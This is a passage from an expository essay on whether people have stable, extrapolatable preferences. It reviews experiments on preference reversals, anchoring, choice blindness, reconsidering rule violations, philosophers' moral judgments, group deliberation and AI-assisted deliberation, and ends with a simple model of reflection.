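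A brain scan might settle the matter if it showed, for instance, that the book works by dulling her ability to imagine other people's pain. But it might show only that she understood the book, found it moving and came to care about different things. The investigator would then know everything about how she changed and still have to decide whether to call it a mistake. The theorem allows either that Ana's weight on free time is hidden, as Alice's goal is, or that it depends on such a decision.

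## Laboratory evidence on whether people have stable preferences to begin with

An investigator who estimates Ana's weight on free time assumes that she had one before he asked. Psychologists and economists have tested this kind of assumption by asking people about the same preference in two different ways, or by giving them an irrelevant hint first. If the answers differ, people may have a settled preference that they report badly, or they may be making up their answers on the spot.

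### One pair of bets, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- The P bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The P bet offers a higher chance of winning and the $ bet a bigger prize, but their average payoffs are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

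Many chose the P bet but then asked a higher price for the $ bet. On average, the students priced the P bets 7 cents below their expected value and the $ bets $3.56 above it. Someone who priced the pair above this way would ask about $3.88 for the P bet and $7.50 for the $ bet.

No utility function can produce both answers. A person's lowest selling price for a bet is the amount of money she likes exactly as much as the bet. If she likes the P bet more than the $ bet, and prefers more money to less, her price for the P bet must be higher. A trader could exploit someone who gives both answers. He sells her the $ bet for $7.50, lets her swap it for the P bet, which she prefers, and buys the P bet back for $3.88. She has lost $3.62 and owns neither bet, so he can repeat the trades.

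Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their ranking in this way every time they had chosen the P bet. They didn't seem indifferent when they chose. About two thirds never described a preference as "slight", and they rated the preferences they later reversed just as strong as the others.

Imaginary bets give people little reason to think hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another experiment with 14 students who played for real money on a roulette wheel. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet after the student had named a price. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold at the offer, and otherwise played the bet. Under this rule, a student who exaggerates her price gains nothing and may miss an offer she would have liked to accept. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, and was reminded of the first two answers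 before giving the last. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least some of their rankings.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. A professional dealer ran the game for 44 players, who bet their own money and won or lost up to about $83. Reversals were as common there as among the students who had made imaginary bets.

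| Experiment | People | Reversed after choosing the P bet | Reversed after choosing the $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices with real money | 14 | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | 44 | 81% | 10% |

The buying prices are weaker evidence, because someone who pays for a bet ends up with less money, whether she wins or loses, than if she had been given it, and utility theory allows some reversals in that case.

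The casino players may have asked high prices because they enjoyed gambling and wanted to keep their bets. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included bets that lose money on average, which players could pay the dealer to take away. A player who likes to gamble should pay little to escape any of them. But in 85 of 112 cases, players chose the $ bet as the less bad of the two and then offered more to be rid of it. This result is less secure than the one for favourable bets, because they had to leave out 182 of 530 pairs of answers, mostly where a player had treated one bet as worth having and the other as worth avoiding.

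### Why random mistakes are not enough

Suppose each person has one true ranking of the two bets but sometimes makes a mistake in choosing or in pricing. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the P bet. Let a be the share of answers that favour the P bet in both tasks and d the share that favour the $ bet in both. Let b be the share in which the person chooses the P bet and prices the $ bet higher, and c the share with the opposite pattern. If mistakes in the two tasks are independent, and equally likely whichever bet the person prefers, then

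p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. Even at 0.25, the model requires b and c to be equal, and b was about 14 times as large as c. Models in which the preferences themselves fluctuate can produce lopsided reversals, but only with patterns of fluctuation that are hard to justify.

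Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the risk, but not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets can compare them feature by feature and has no such starting point. The experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the $ bet's possible loss compared with the P bet's, the more people chose the P bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the possible losses had no such effect on prices. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but not choices. More recent eye-tracking research suggests that the task affects how much attention people give to probabilities and to amounts.

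In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the reversals away by testing whether people had misunderstood the task, lacked an incentive to answer carefully, or asked high prices out of bargaining habit. Among people paid according to their answers, about 70% of choices of the P bet were reversals, compared with 56% among people who received a flat payment. Later work questions whether the usual way of measuring reversals shows that the incentive made them more common, but the incentive didn't eliminate them. Collins and James (2015) describe the reversals as robust to Grether and Plott's changes of method.

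The reversals show that choosing and pricing can't both accurately report one ranking, though one of them still could. In the casino paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that people's shortcuts may "do an injustice" to their "underlying system of values". If so, pricing is like the questionnaire that always reads Ana's weight 0.1 too low, and an investigator who knew the size of the bias could correct for it.

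### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec kept the question the same but varied an irrelevant number, or anchor, that people considered first. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay for it. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

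Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The arbitrary digits affected how much students would pay for each product but had little effect on which one they valued more.

An investigator could easily mistake such orderly answers for a settled preference. Suppose he first asks Ana whether she would give up $15,000 a year for three more free hours a week. She refuses, says about $7,500 would be right, and later values six hours at $15,000. Both answers imply that w is 0.6. If he had started with $1,000, she might have settled on $4,000 for three hours and $8,000 for six, which both imply that w is about 0.44. Each pair of answers is internally consistent, but the first pair favours job A and the second favours job B.

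Students who don't know what a keyboard costs might reasonably rely on any number they are given, so Ariely and colleagues tested something people could experience fully before pricing it, a high-pitched noise played through headphones. All 132 participants heard 30 seconds of it. One group then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third was given no price. Then, in nine trials, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group given no price. Across the groups, people asked for more when the noise lasted longer, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds.

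Another experiment used longer noises, with the first three digits of the participant's social security number as the anchor. The 90 participants with lower numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with higher numbers for $5.76. They then ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and the anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking. People may therefore have a fairly stable dislike of a noise without a stable rate for converting that dislike into dollars. Ana's w is a conversion rate of this kind, so it may be unstable too.

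Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. If a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, her existing preferences don't determine whether she accepts it at $25. If she does accept, she will remember that and agree to pay at least $25 for a better bottle. Her later answers are consistent with her first, even though the first was arbitrary.

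The range resembles the case where Ana's weight on free time is no more definite than "between 0.4 and 0.6". An arbitrary first question might lead her to act on 0.45 or 0.55, and so take a different job. It would not make her prefer job B to job C, because C is better for her at every weight in the range. The experiments fit the idea that people's preferences are partly indefinite better than the idea that they have none.

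People may have treated the anchors as information about a fair payment. To test this, Ariely and colleagues had 44 students price three noises, with a new anchor before each. One group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw the same numbers in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had received the same information. But the group that began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and the group that began with 90 cents asked for 63, even though the first group had just seen 90 cents and the second had just seen 10.

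### Attempts to repeat the anchoring results

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran the first noise experiment. People who saw the 50-cent anchor asked for about 29% more than those who saw the 10-cent anchor, a little over half the original difference. The result was also compatible with no effect (p = 0.253).

They argue for caution about first findings in general, because the share of positive results that are false depends on how many of the tested effects are real and how often the tests detect them, as well as on the 5% significance threshold. Suppose that one in ten of the effects researchers look for is real and that their tests detect a real effect 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 tests, they will find 80 of the 100 real effects and wrongly report 45 of the 900 that aren't real, so 36% of their positive results will be false. With less sensitive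 tests, the share would be higher.

In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on their blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson dispute that this was a failure to replicate. They argue that the new experiment was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizable one. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations in the original and 0.26 in the replication, but the replication's margin of error reached 0.64. Nearly half of the answers in the replication were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to pull them down.

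Simonsohn and colleagues also examined the original p-values. When researchers try many analyses until one gives a significant result, their p-values tend to lie just under 0.05. Four of the five original studies had p-values below 0.01 and the fifth was below 0.02, as expected from a real effect. Simonsohn repeats the social security exercise with his students each year and reports that the effect replicates, once using tickets to see Jerry Seinfeld.

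In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note that anchors reliably affect estimates of facts, but that studies of their effect on preferences have had inconsistent results. A meta-analysis of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, co-written by Maniadis, found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. Paying people for careful answers made no clear difference. The effect was larger when the anchor was not random, perhaps because people can take such a number as a hint about the market price. In one large experiment, people first considered selling a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and that price didn't change how much they asked for it.

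The gap between $16 and $56 is therefore a poor estimate of how much an arbitrary number usually changes people's valuations. Even a moderate average effect is a problem for an investigator if Ana's weight is close to 0.5.

### Reasons for a choice one did not make

Anchors influence people before they answer. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) instead intervened after people had chosen, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three trials per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

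Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and about a quarter when the researchers also counted suspicions voiced later. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call the effect choice blindness.

Failing to notice a swapped photograph doesn't show that someone had no preference. Participants trusted the experimenters, didn't expect sleight of hand, and had nothing at stake in a stranger's photograph. A better test is whether the false feedback changes what they prefer later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the swap and then showed participants the same pairs again. Participants were more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected, and rated those faces as more attractive when each was shown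 by itself.

This design avoids a weakness of earlier research on how choosing affects liking. Someone who rates a painting more highly after picking it may have preferred it all along. In the card trick, participants had picked the other face, so their later liking is unlikely to reflect an old preference. They seem to have adjusted their preferences to fit what they believed they had decided, much as Ariely and colleagues think shoppers do with their first price.

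### Constructed or discovered

Researchers have interpreted these findings in two competing ways since the mid-1990s. Paul Slovic, who ran the betting experiments with Lichtenstein, came to think that people construct many preferences while answering, using methods that depend on the question. Plott proposed instead that people's first answers may be impulsive and confused, but that they discover their preferences through practice, feedback and incentives.

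A person's answers could become steadier with repetition whether people discover their preferences or construct them, so we can't tell which view is right from steadiness alone. If people discover their preferences, those who start from different anchors should end up naming similar prices, and people should come to put the higher price on the option they choose. If they construct them, the groups' prices may stay different even as each person becomes consistent.

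Repetition makes reversals between bets less common. Collins and James report this result for a 1996 study by Cox and Grether, in which people bid for bets in repeated auctions. After several rounds, the bids mostly agreed with the choices. In other experiments with repetition and feedback, the reversals that remained were about equally common in both directions. Random mistakes around a single preference would produce that pattern, so this evidence favours Plott.

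Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions moved their bids towards the market price. A bidder who lowers her price for the $ bet after seeing other people's bids may be learning what the bet is worth to her, or she may be copying the other bidders.

Ariely and colleagues ran auctions that help distinguish these possibilities. Fifty-three students, in groups of six to eight, bid the payment they would accept for listening to the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it, and each received the fourth-lowest bid. Everyone in a group had first considered the same anchor, either 10 cents or $1. Over nine rounds, bids drew closer together within seven of the eight groups. But bids in groups with different anchors didn't move toward each other, and the average bid for a minute of noise was 67 cents with the low anchor and $2.11 with the high one. Someone who observed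 only one group might have concluded that its members were discovering the true price of the noise.

The individual pricing experiment gave a similar result. Asking prices fell after the first three trials, but the researchers detected no narrowing of the gap between anchor groups across all nine. This is weak evidence that the gap stayed the same, and a defender of discovered preferences could reasonably ask for more than 25 minutes of practice. Still, the noise was simple and people had already heard a sample, so they should have been able to discover quite quickly how much they disliked it.

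The evidence supports each view in a different setting. Practice brings people's answers about bets closer together, while the prices people put on hearing an unfamiliar noise can settle wherever they started. An investigator can check which is happening by giving Ana's questions to similar people in different orders and with different anchors. If they all come to put similar weights on free time, that is better evidence of a shared preference than any one person's consistency. Practice is harder to provide, because Ana may choose between careers only a few times in her life, and each job may change what she wants from the next.

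### Beyond bets, prices and faces

Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets with nearly equal expected values, so a reversal cost people little in a single play. A shortcut that saves effort might serve them well in ordinary life, where nobody designs the choices to catch them out. Unstable preferences between closely matched options don't show that preferences are equally unstable when one option is much better for the person choosing. A student who can't say whether a keyboard is worth $16 or $56 may be certain that she would give up a job to look after her sister.

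Deep commitments also have a longer history than the preferences tested in these experiments. Ariely and colleagues ask whether earlier decisions guide only very similar ones or affect how people value pleasure and discomfort in general. If the influence were general, the decisions adults have already made would fix their price for almost anything, including an annoying noise. The experiments suggest that the influence is narrower. But someone who has cared for her sister for 20 years has made many decisions about that care, and can draw on them when she has to decide about it again.

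Those earlier decisions could explain why her commitment is stable, but they don't show that it existed before the first of them. It may have begun almost by accident. An accidental origin wouldn't prevent anyone from extrapolating her preferences, because she can still have a definite commitment today.

There is some evidence that preferences are also unstable on more serious matters than photographs and chocolates. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) surveyed people's opinions on moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two of their answers. When the participants went back over the survey, 69% missed at least one of the changes, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. But agreeing with a printed sentence takes much less commitment than living by it, and a person who had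 organised her life around one of the principles would be harder to fool.

Ana's weight on free time falls somewhere between a moral commitment and the price someone puts on hearing a noise. She has years of experience of being tired and short of money, so she may have firm views about both. But she has probably never had to put a dollar value on an evening, so the first figure anyone suggests could influence her answer.

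## Experiments in which people reconsider their preferences

Suppose Ana says that three more free hours a week are worth $7,500 a year to her, but then chooses job B over job A. Her answer implies a weight of 0.6 on free time, while her choice implies a weight below 0.5. An investigator could point out the conflict and let her change either one. This would be a very small extrapolation, since Ana would learn only that her answer and her choice conflict.

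Experimenters have mostly asked people to reconsider choices between gambles, because it is easy to prove that two such choices conflict. They have also asked philosophers to reflect on moral cases and citizens to discuss politics.

### Arguments for and against an axiom

In 1952, Allais asked Savage to choose between gambles with the same structure as the ones involving $2,400 and $2,500. Savage gave the answers that violate his own theory, but he later changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable for a cautious person.

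In a 1968 study described by Mongin (2019), Kenneth MacCrimmon put a version of this dispute to business people. He gave each participant two written answers, supposedly from other people, one defending the independence axiom and the other arguing that certainty is a good reason to break it. Participants said which they preferred and why, and MacCrimmon then interviewed them. He reported that participants shifted towards the axiom during the interviews, but they may have heard his explanations as attempts to persuade them. Mongin adds that MacCrimmon's version of the gambles changed the meaning of the axiom, which compromises the results.

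Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead of interviews in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Their 29 participants made their choices, read an argument against those choices, and chose again. Those who had broken the axiom read Savage's argument that a chance of winning the same amount under both options can't be a reason to prefer one of them. Those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Few people changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern.

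The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, so economists later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first 60 people broke the axiom, and after reading the arguments 61 did. But 32 of the 60 who had broken the axiom now followed it, and 33 of the 87 who had followed it now broke it. Thirty-one of those 33 switched to the pattern that Allais had defended. Random changes of mind would have produced the opposite pattern more often, so Allais's argument probably persuaded some of them.

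These participants read only the argument against their own choices. In a related experiment, the people who read both arguments were no more or less likely to switch. An investigator therefore can't assume that reflection would remove Ana's attachment to certainty, and reflection might even create such an attachment.

### Rules that people endorse and then break

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) relied on participants' own principles instead of an experimenter's arguments. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity and independence. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves. About 85% accepted any given rule, even though people generally dislike having choices made for them.

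The participants then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which tempted them to break the rules. For example, one rule was that removing an option someone didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. She would break it if she picked a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, then switched to the 40% chance of $6 when the 20% chance of $7 was removed. Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't.

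Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change any of the choices, do both, or change nothing. In 47% of these conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

People might also change their choices because they think the experimenter expects them to. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as one requiring anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Only about 10% of participants accepted any given opposite rule. A follow-up study tested independence and its opposite on 500 people online.

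| Rule that the choices broke | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, six standard rules | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Laboratory, their opposites | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Online, independence | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Online, opposite of independence | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the remaining cases, people either dropped the rule and also changed their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

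The laboratory results suggest that participants responded to what the rules required. They usually kept a sensible rule and changed their choices to fit it, but dropped an absurd one. People who had accepted both a rule and its opposite also treated the two differently, so careless participants choosing absurd rules don't fully explain the difference.

The online results are much less reassuring, because people were as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Some had probably misunderstood the rules, since those who did worse on comprehension questions were more likely to accept the opposite. An investigator who saw only the first online row might have concluded that three in ten conflicts revealed a hidden commitment to independence.

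The online participants also took a test made up of questions with tempting wrong answers. People with above-average scores changed their choices to fit independence 27% of the time and dropped the rule 30% of the time. For those with below-average scores, the figures were 36% and 17%. If careful thought led people to accept independence, the high scorers should have sided with it more often, not less. People who changed their choices to fit the rule also responded faster than those who dropped it, taking 28 seconds compared with 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that speed may indicate a strong preference, but some people may simply have chosen the easiest option.

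Tiredness may explain some of the conflicts that people left unresolved, so not all of them should count as considered rejections of consistency. In a version of the experiment where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

### Reasons to break a rule

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) argue that this design made the standard rules look too attractive. It presented them beside absurd rules, which would make any sensible rule more appealing, and it displayed the gambles in a way that gave no hint of why someone might want to break a rule. Only people who had accepted a rule and then broken it could revise their answers, so those who had rejected it from the start could not.

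Herweg and colleagues removed the absurd rules, let all participants revise their answers, and used gambles like these, which are decided by a single random draw:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but Gamble 1 offers a 42% chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only a 38% chance. A standard rule therefore requires everyone to choose Gamble 1. But someone who does so has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that she would have won €30 with Gamble 2. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose Gamble 2. They may have misread the odds or wanted to avoid that regret.

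Of the 237 participants in the main analysis, 83% accepted the rule requiring Gamble 1, but only 40% accepted a rule closely related to independence. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ends up accepting and following the rule, and as intentional if she ends up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the cases fit one of these descriptions, and 70% of those were intentional.

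This figure may be too high. A participant would count as breaking a rule on purpose even if she rejected it only because she likes choosing for herself, and left her original answers alone because she was tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figure may err in the other direction, because they left out anyone who rejected a rule from the start. Together, the studies suggest that people regard some of their violations as mistakes and stand by others, and that the proportions depend heavily on the rule and how the experimenter presents it.

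### Reconsidering the same choices several times

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. They presented the same choice in different ways, for example by showing a risk unfolding in two stages or showing only the final chances. When a student's choices differed, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could then change one choice, both or neither. They invited some of the students to repeat the exercise two to four weeks later, and 237 did.

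Among these 237, the rate of inconsistency between different presentations fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% by the end of the second session. The rate of circular preferences, like Francene's ranking of three cities, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because they were asked to. But this doesn't rule out pressure to look consistent, since a student who felt that pressure would also have left consistent pairs unchanged.

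Standard theory says that a choice shouldn't depend on what might have happened but didn't. Students often broke this rule. Unlike with other rules, repeated reconsideration didn't reduce how often students broke this one. If they had been trying only to please the researchers, they should have become more consistent here too.

A person with conflicting preferences can become consistent by revising either one. Ana could resolve the conflict in her answers by taking job A, or by lowering the value she puts on three free hours from $7,500 to $4,000, which implies a weight of about 0.44. An experimenter would count either revision as a success, but the two revisions lead to different jobs.

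Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in how much risk the students were willing to take on average after revising their answers, although the estimates were imprecise. The estimated random variation in the students' answers fell by 70%. We would expect this if each student had a fixed attitude to risk and was learning to report it more accurately. But the 70% estimate assumes that such an attitude exists and counts every departure from it as an error. Students who settled on an attitude during the experiment would also have given steadier answers.

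Benjamin and colleagues defend their method with the same idea that underlies Railton's full-information account. They assume that revised choices are closer to what people would want under ideal conditions, though they acknowledge that a partial improvement can sometimes make things worse. Suppose Ana exaggerates both how exhausting long hours are and how frightening debt is, and the two errors cancel out. If an hour's reflection corrects only the first, she may end up further from the weight she would reach after correcting both. The researchers found no sign of such reversals within a session, but we can't tell from that what months of further thought would do.

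### Reflection by moral philosophers

Ordinary participants may be bad at this kind of thinking because they rarely practise it, so the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers. They used cases such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can save the five by diverting the trolley towards one other person, and in another, by pushing a person into its path. People who have just judged the pushing version tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly.

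In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. This is a serious problem for anyone using reflective equilibrium, since a philosopher might have reached a different equilibrium if she had seen the same cases in another order.

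Their 2015 study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether thinking longer would help. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This reduced neither the effect of order nor the effect of wording in a second problem, where a programme to fight a disease could be described by how many people it would save or how many would die. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or already had a stable opinion, were affected as much as the others.

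The forced pause was short, and a philosopher who spent years writing about the trolley problem might notice the order in which she had seen the cases and correct for it. But the study is evidence against relying on people's reports that their views are settled.

What people think about also affects their answers. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Each person judged 48 moral dilemmas. In all three experiments, those told to think about reasons for their answers gave more weight to moral norms, such as the one against lying, than those told to rely on intuition. Time spent thinking didn't explain the difference. In the third experiment, another group thought carefully about their intuitions, and their answers showed no similar increase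 in the weight given to norms.

The effect on how much weight people gave to consequences was less consistent and appeared in only one of the three experiments. The results show that two instructions that both sound like "reflect carefully" can lead to different moral judgements, so someone designing an idealisation procedure would have to choose between them. Because the experiments compared separate groups, they don't show how any individual changed her mind.

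### Discussion in like-minded and mixed groups

Most people work out what they want partly by talking to others. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and divided them into ten groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on a position. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after the discussions.

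After the discussions, the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers. Members of the same group disagreed less, and views in the two cities differed more. As in the auctions over the unpleasant noise, agreement within a group didn't show that its members had discovered what they really wanted.

Several things can push a like-minded group towards an extreme. People may want to be liked, or become more confident when others agree with them. They also hear a lopsided set of arguments. For example, six people might each know three arguments for a climate treaty that nobody else in the group knows, and all know the same one argument against it. After they share these, each person knows 18 arguments for the treaty and still only one against. They are all better informed and have more reason to support the treaty than before.

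The same process can bring views in a mixed group closer together. If three members each bring three different arguments for the treaty and the other three each bring three against, everyone leaves knowing nine arguments on each side.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to give people this broader range of arguments. Organisers invite a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then talk in mixed groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with one another. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, and they record their opinions privately before and after.

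In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), they report that supporters of the two parties moved closer together on policy and came to dislike each other less. The researchers compared the participants with a control group that didn't attend, so national news during the same period can't easily explain the change.

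Mixed groups don't always converge, either. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme. They consider a discussion good if it moves people towards their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones people would hold with unlimited information and reflection. These attitudes are very close to what other authors call idealised preferences. Nobody can observe them, so the researchers tested only for patterns that might suggest movement in the wrong direction.

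We can't tell how much of the contrast between the deliberative polls and the Colorado study is due to mixed membership, because the polls also provided briefings, moderators, experts and more time, and didn't ask groups to agree. But mixed groups have one clear advantage as a form of idealisation, because people in a like-minded group may never hear some of the relevant arguments.

Deciding what counts as balanced still requires judgement. If the evidence strongly favours one side, giving each side equal time may mislead people. If Ana discussed her jobs with a mixed group, someone would have to decide how many burnt-out doctors and how many poor pensioners to invite. That choice might affect how much weight she gives to free time, even if everyone spoke honestly.

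### Discussion with an AI system

Researchers have begun to use AI systems in place of moderators or opponents. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. It drafted statements that members of a group might all accept, then revised them in response to criticism. In the study, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and groups were often less divided afterwards.

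When people agree on a well-written statement, they may already have shared the values it expresses, or it may have persuaded them. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, raise this problem for studies that use chatbots to make people's political opinions less extreme. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale could have reconsidered the issue, grown tired of the conversation, or deferred to a system that sounded authoritative, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

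Hohnen-Ford and colleagues' prototype, CONSIDER, presents a person with a serious opposing view so that she can understand her own values better, whether or not she changes her mind. They don't think moderation is the right goal for disagreements between coherent systems of values. Better understanding is harder to measure than moderation, because someone who ends with the same opinion may have examined it closely or ignored everything she read. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also discuss Leuenberger's 2025 concern that a personalised AI adviser might narrow people's moral development by extrapolating too cautiously from their existing commitments. For example, an adviser that learned from someone's past choices that she values income might never show her a good case for working less.

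Researchers could test for deference by randomly assigning people to systems that argue for opposite sides. If people usually end up agreeing with whichever system they were given, their new opinions are weak evidence of what they would want on reflection. Asking again a month later would show whether the change lasted, though people can stay persuaded by a bad argument.

### The difference between an afternoon and a life

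Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory sessions lasted about an hour, and even the deliberative poll took only a long weekend. Ana's reflection could take years, during which she might have a child, fall ill or discover that she enjoys a job she expected to hate. Brief experiments are best at revealing errors that people recognise as soon as someone points them out, and are poorly suited to studying changes in preference that require experience.

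The experiments with gambles also give people almost no new facts. Participants know every prize and probability from the start, and learn only that their answers conflict or that there is an argument against them. This makes it easier to study how people handle inconsistency, but the experiments leave out most of the information that full-information accounts require. Deliberative polls provide much more information, but participants receive it along with the opinions of the people around them, so it is hard to separate the effects of learning from those of social influence.

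None of these studies has an independent way to check whether people ended up with the right preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust the revised choices because participants made them with more information. This is reasonable when someone notices that she has misread the odds. It is a weaker reason when someone has heard one side's arguments first, because those arguments also gave her more information.

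Researchers can test whether people reach the same preferences when they hear arguments in different orders or reconsider by different methods. But they can't repeat the whole test on one person, because a person can hear an argument for the first time only once. They have to compare different groups of people and assume that the groups are alike. With a computer model of reflection, the designer can restart from the same point as often as they like.

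## Models and simulations of where reflection leads

A researcher can simulate Ana with slightly different starting preferences, give her the arguments in another order, and see whether she ends up with the same preferences. This can show when a small error in measuring her starting preferences would matter. The researcher still can't learn what the real Ana would want, because he also has to decide how the simulated one reflects.

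### How starting errors shrink or grow

Under one invented rule, the halving rule, each round of reflection changes Ana's weight on free time from w to 0.5w + 0.2. A weight of 0.4 stays the same, and every other weight moves half the distance towards 0.4. Suppose an investigator estimates that w is now 0.48, give or take 0.05. That range is too wide to show which job is better for her. But he can predict that after five rounds her weight will be 0.4025, give or take 0.0016, which makes job B clearly better.

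The halving rule can also turn an indeterminate starting preference into an almost determinate idealised one. If Ana's starting weight is only specified as between 0.4 and 0.6, five rounds narrow the range to between 0.4 and about 0.406. But the rule eventually brings everyone to 0.4, whatever they cared about at the start, much as the hypnotist leaves every client with a weight of 0.7.

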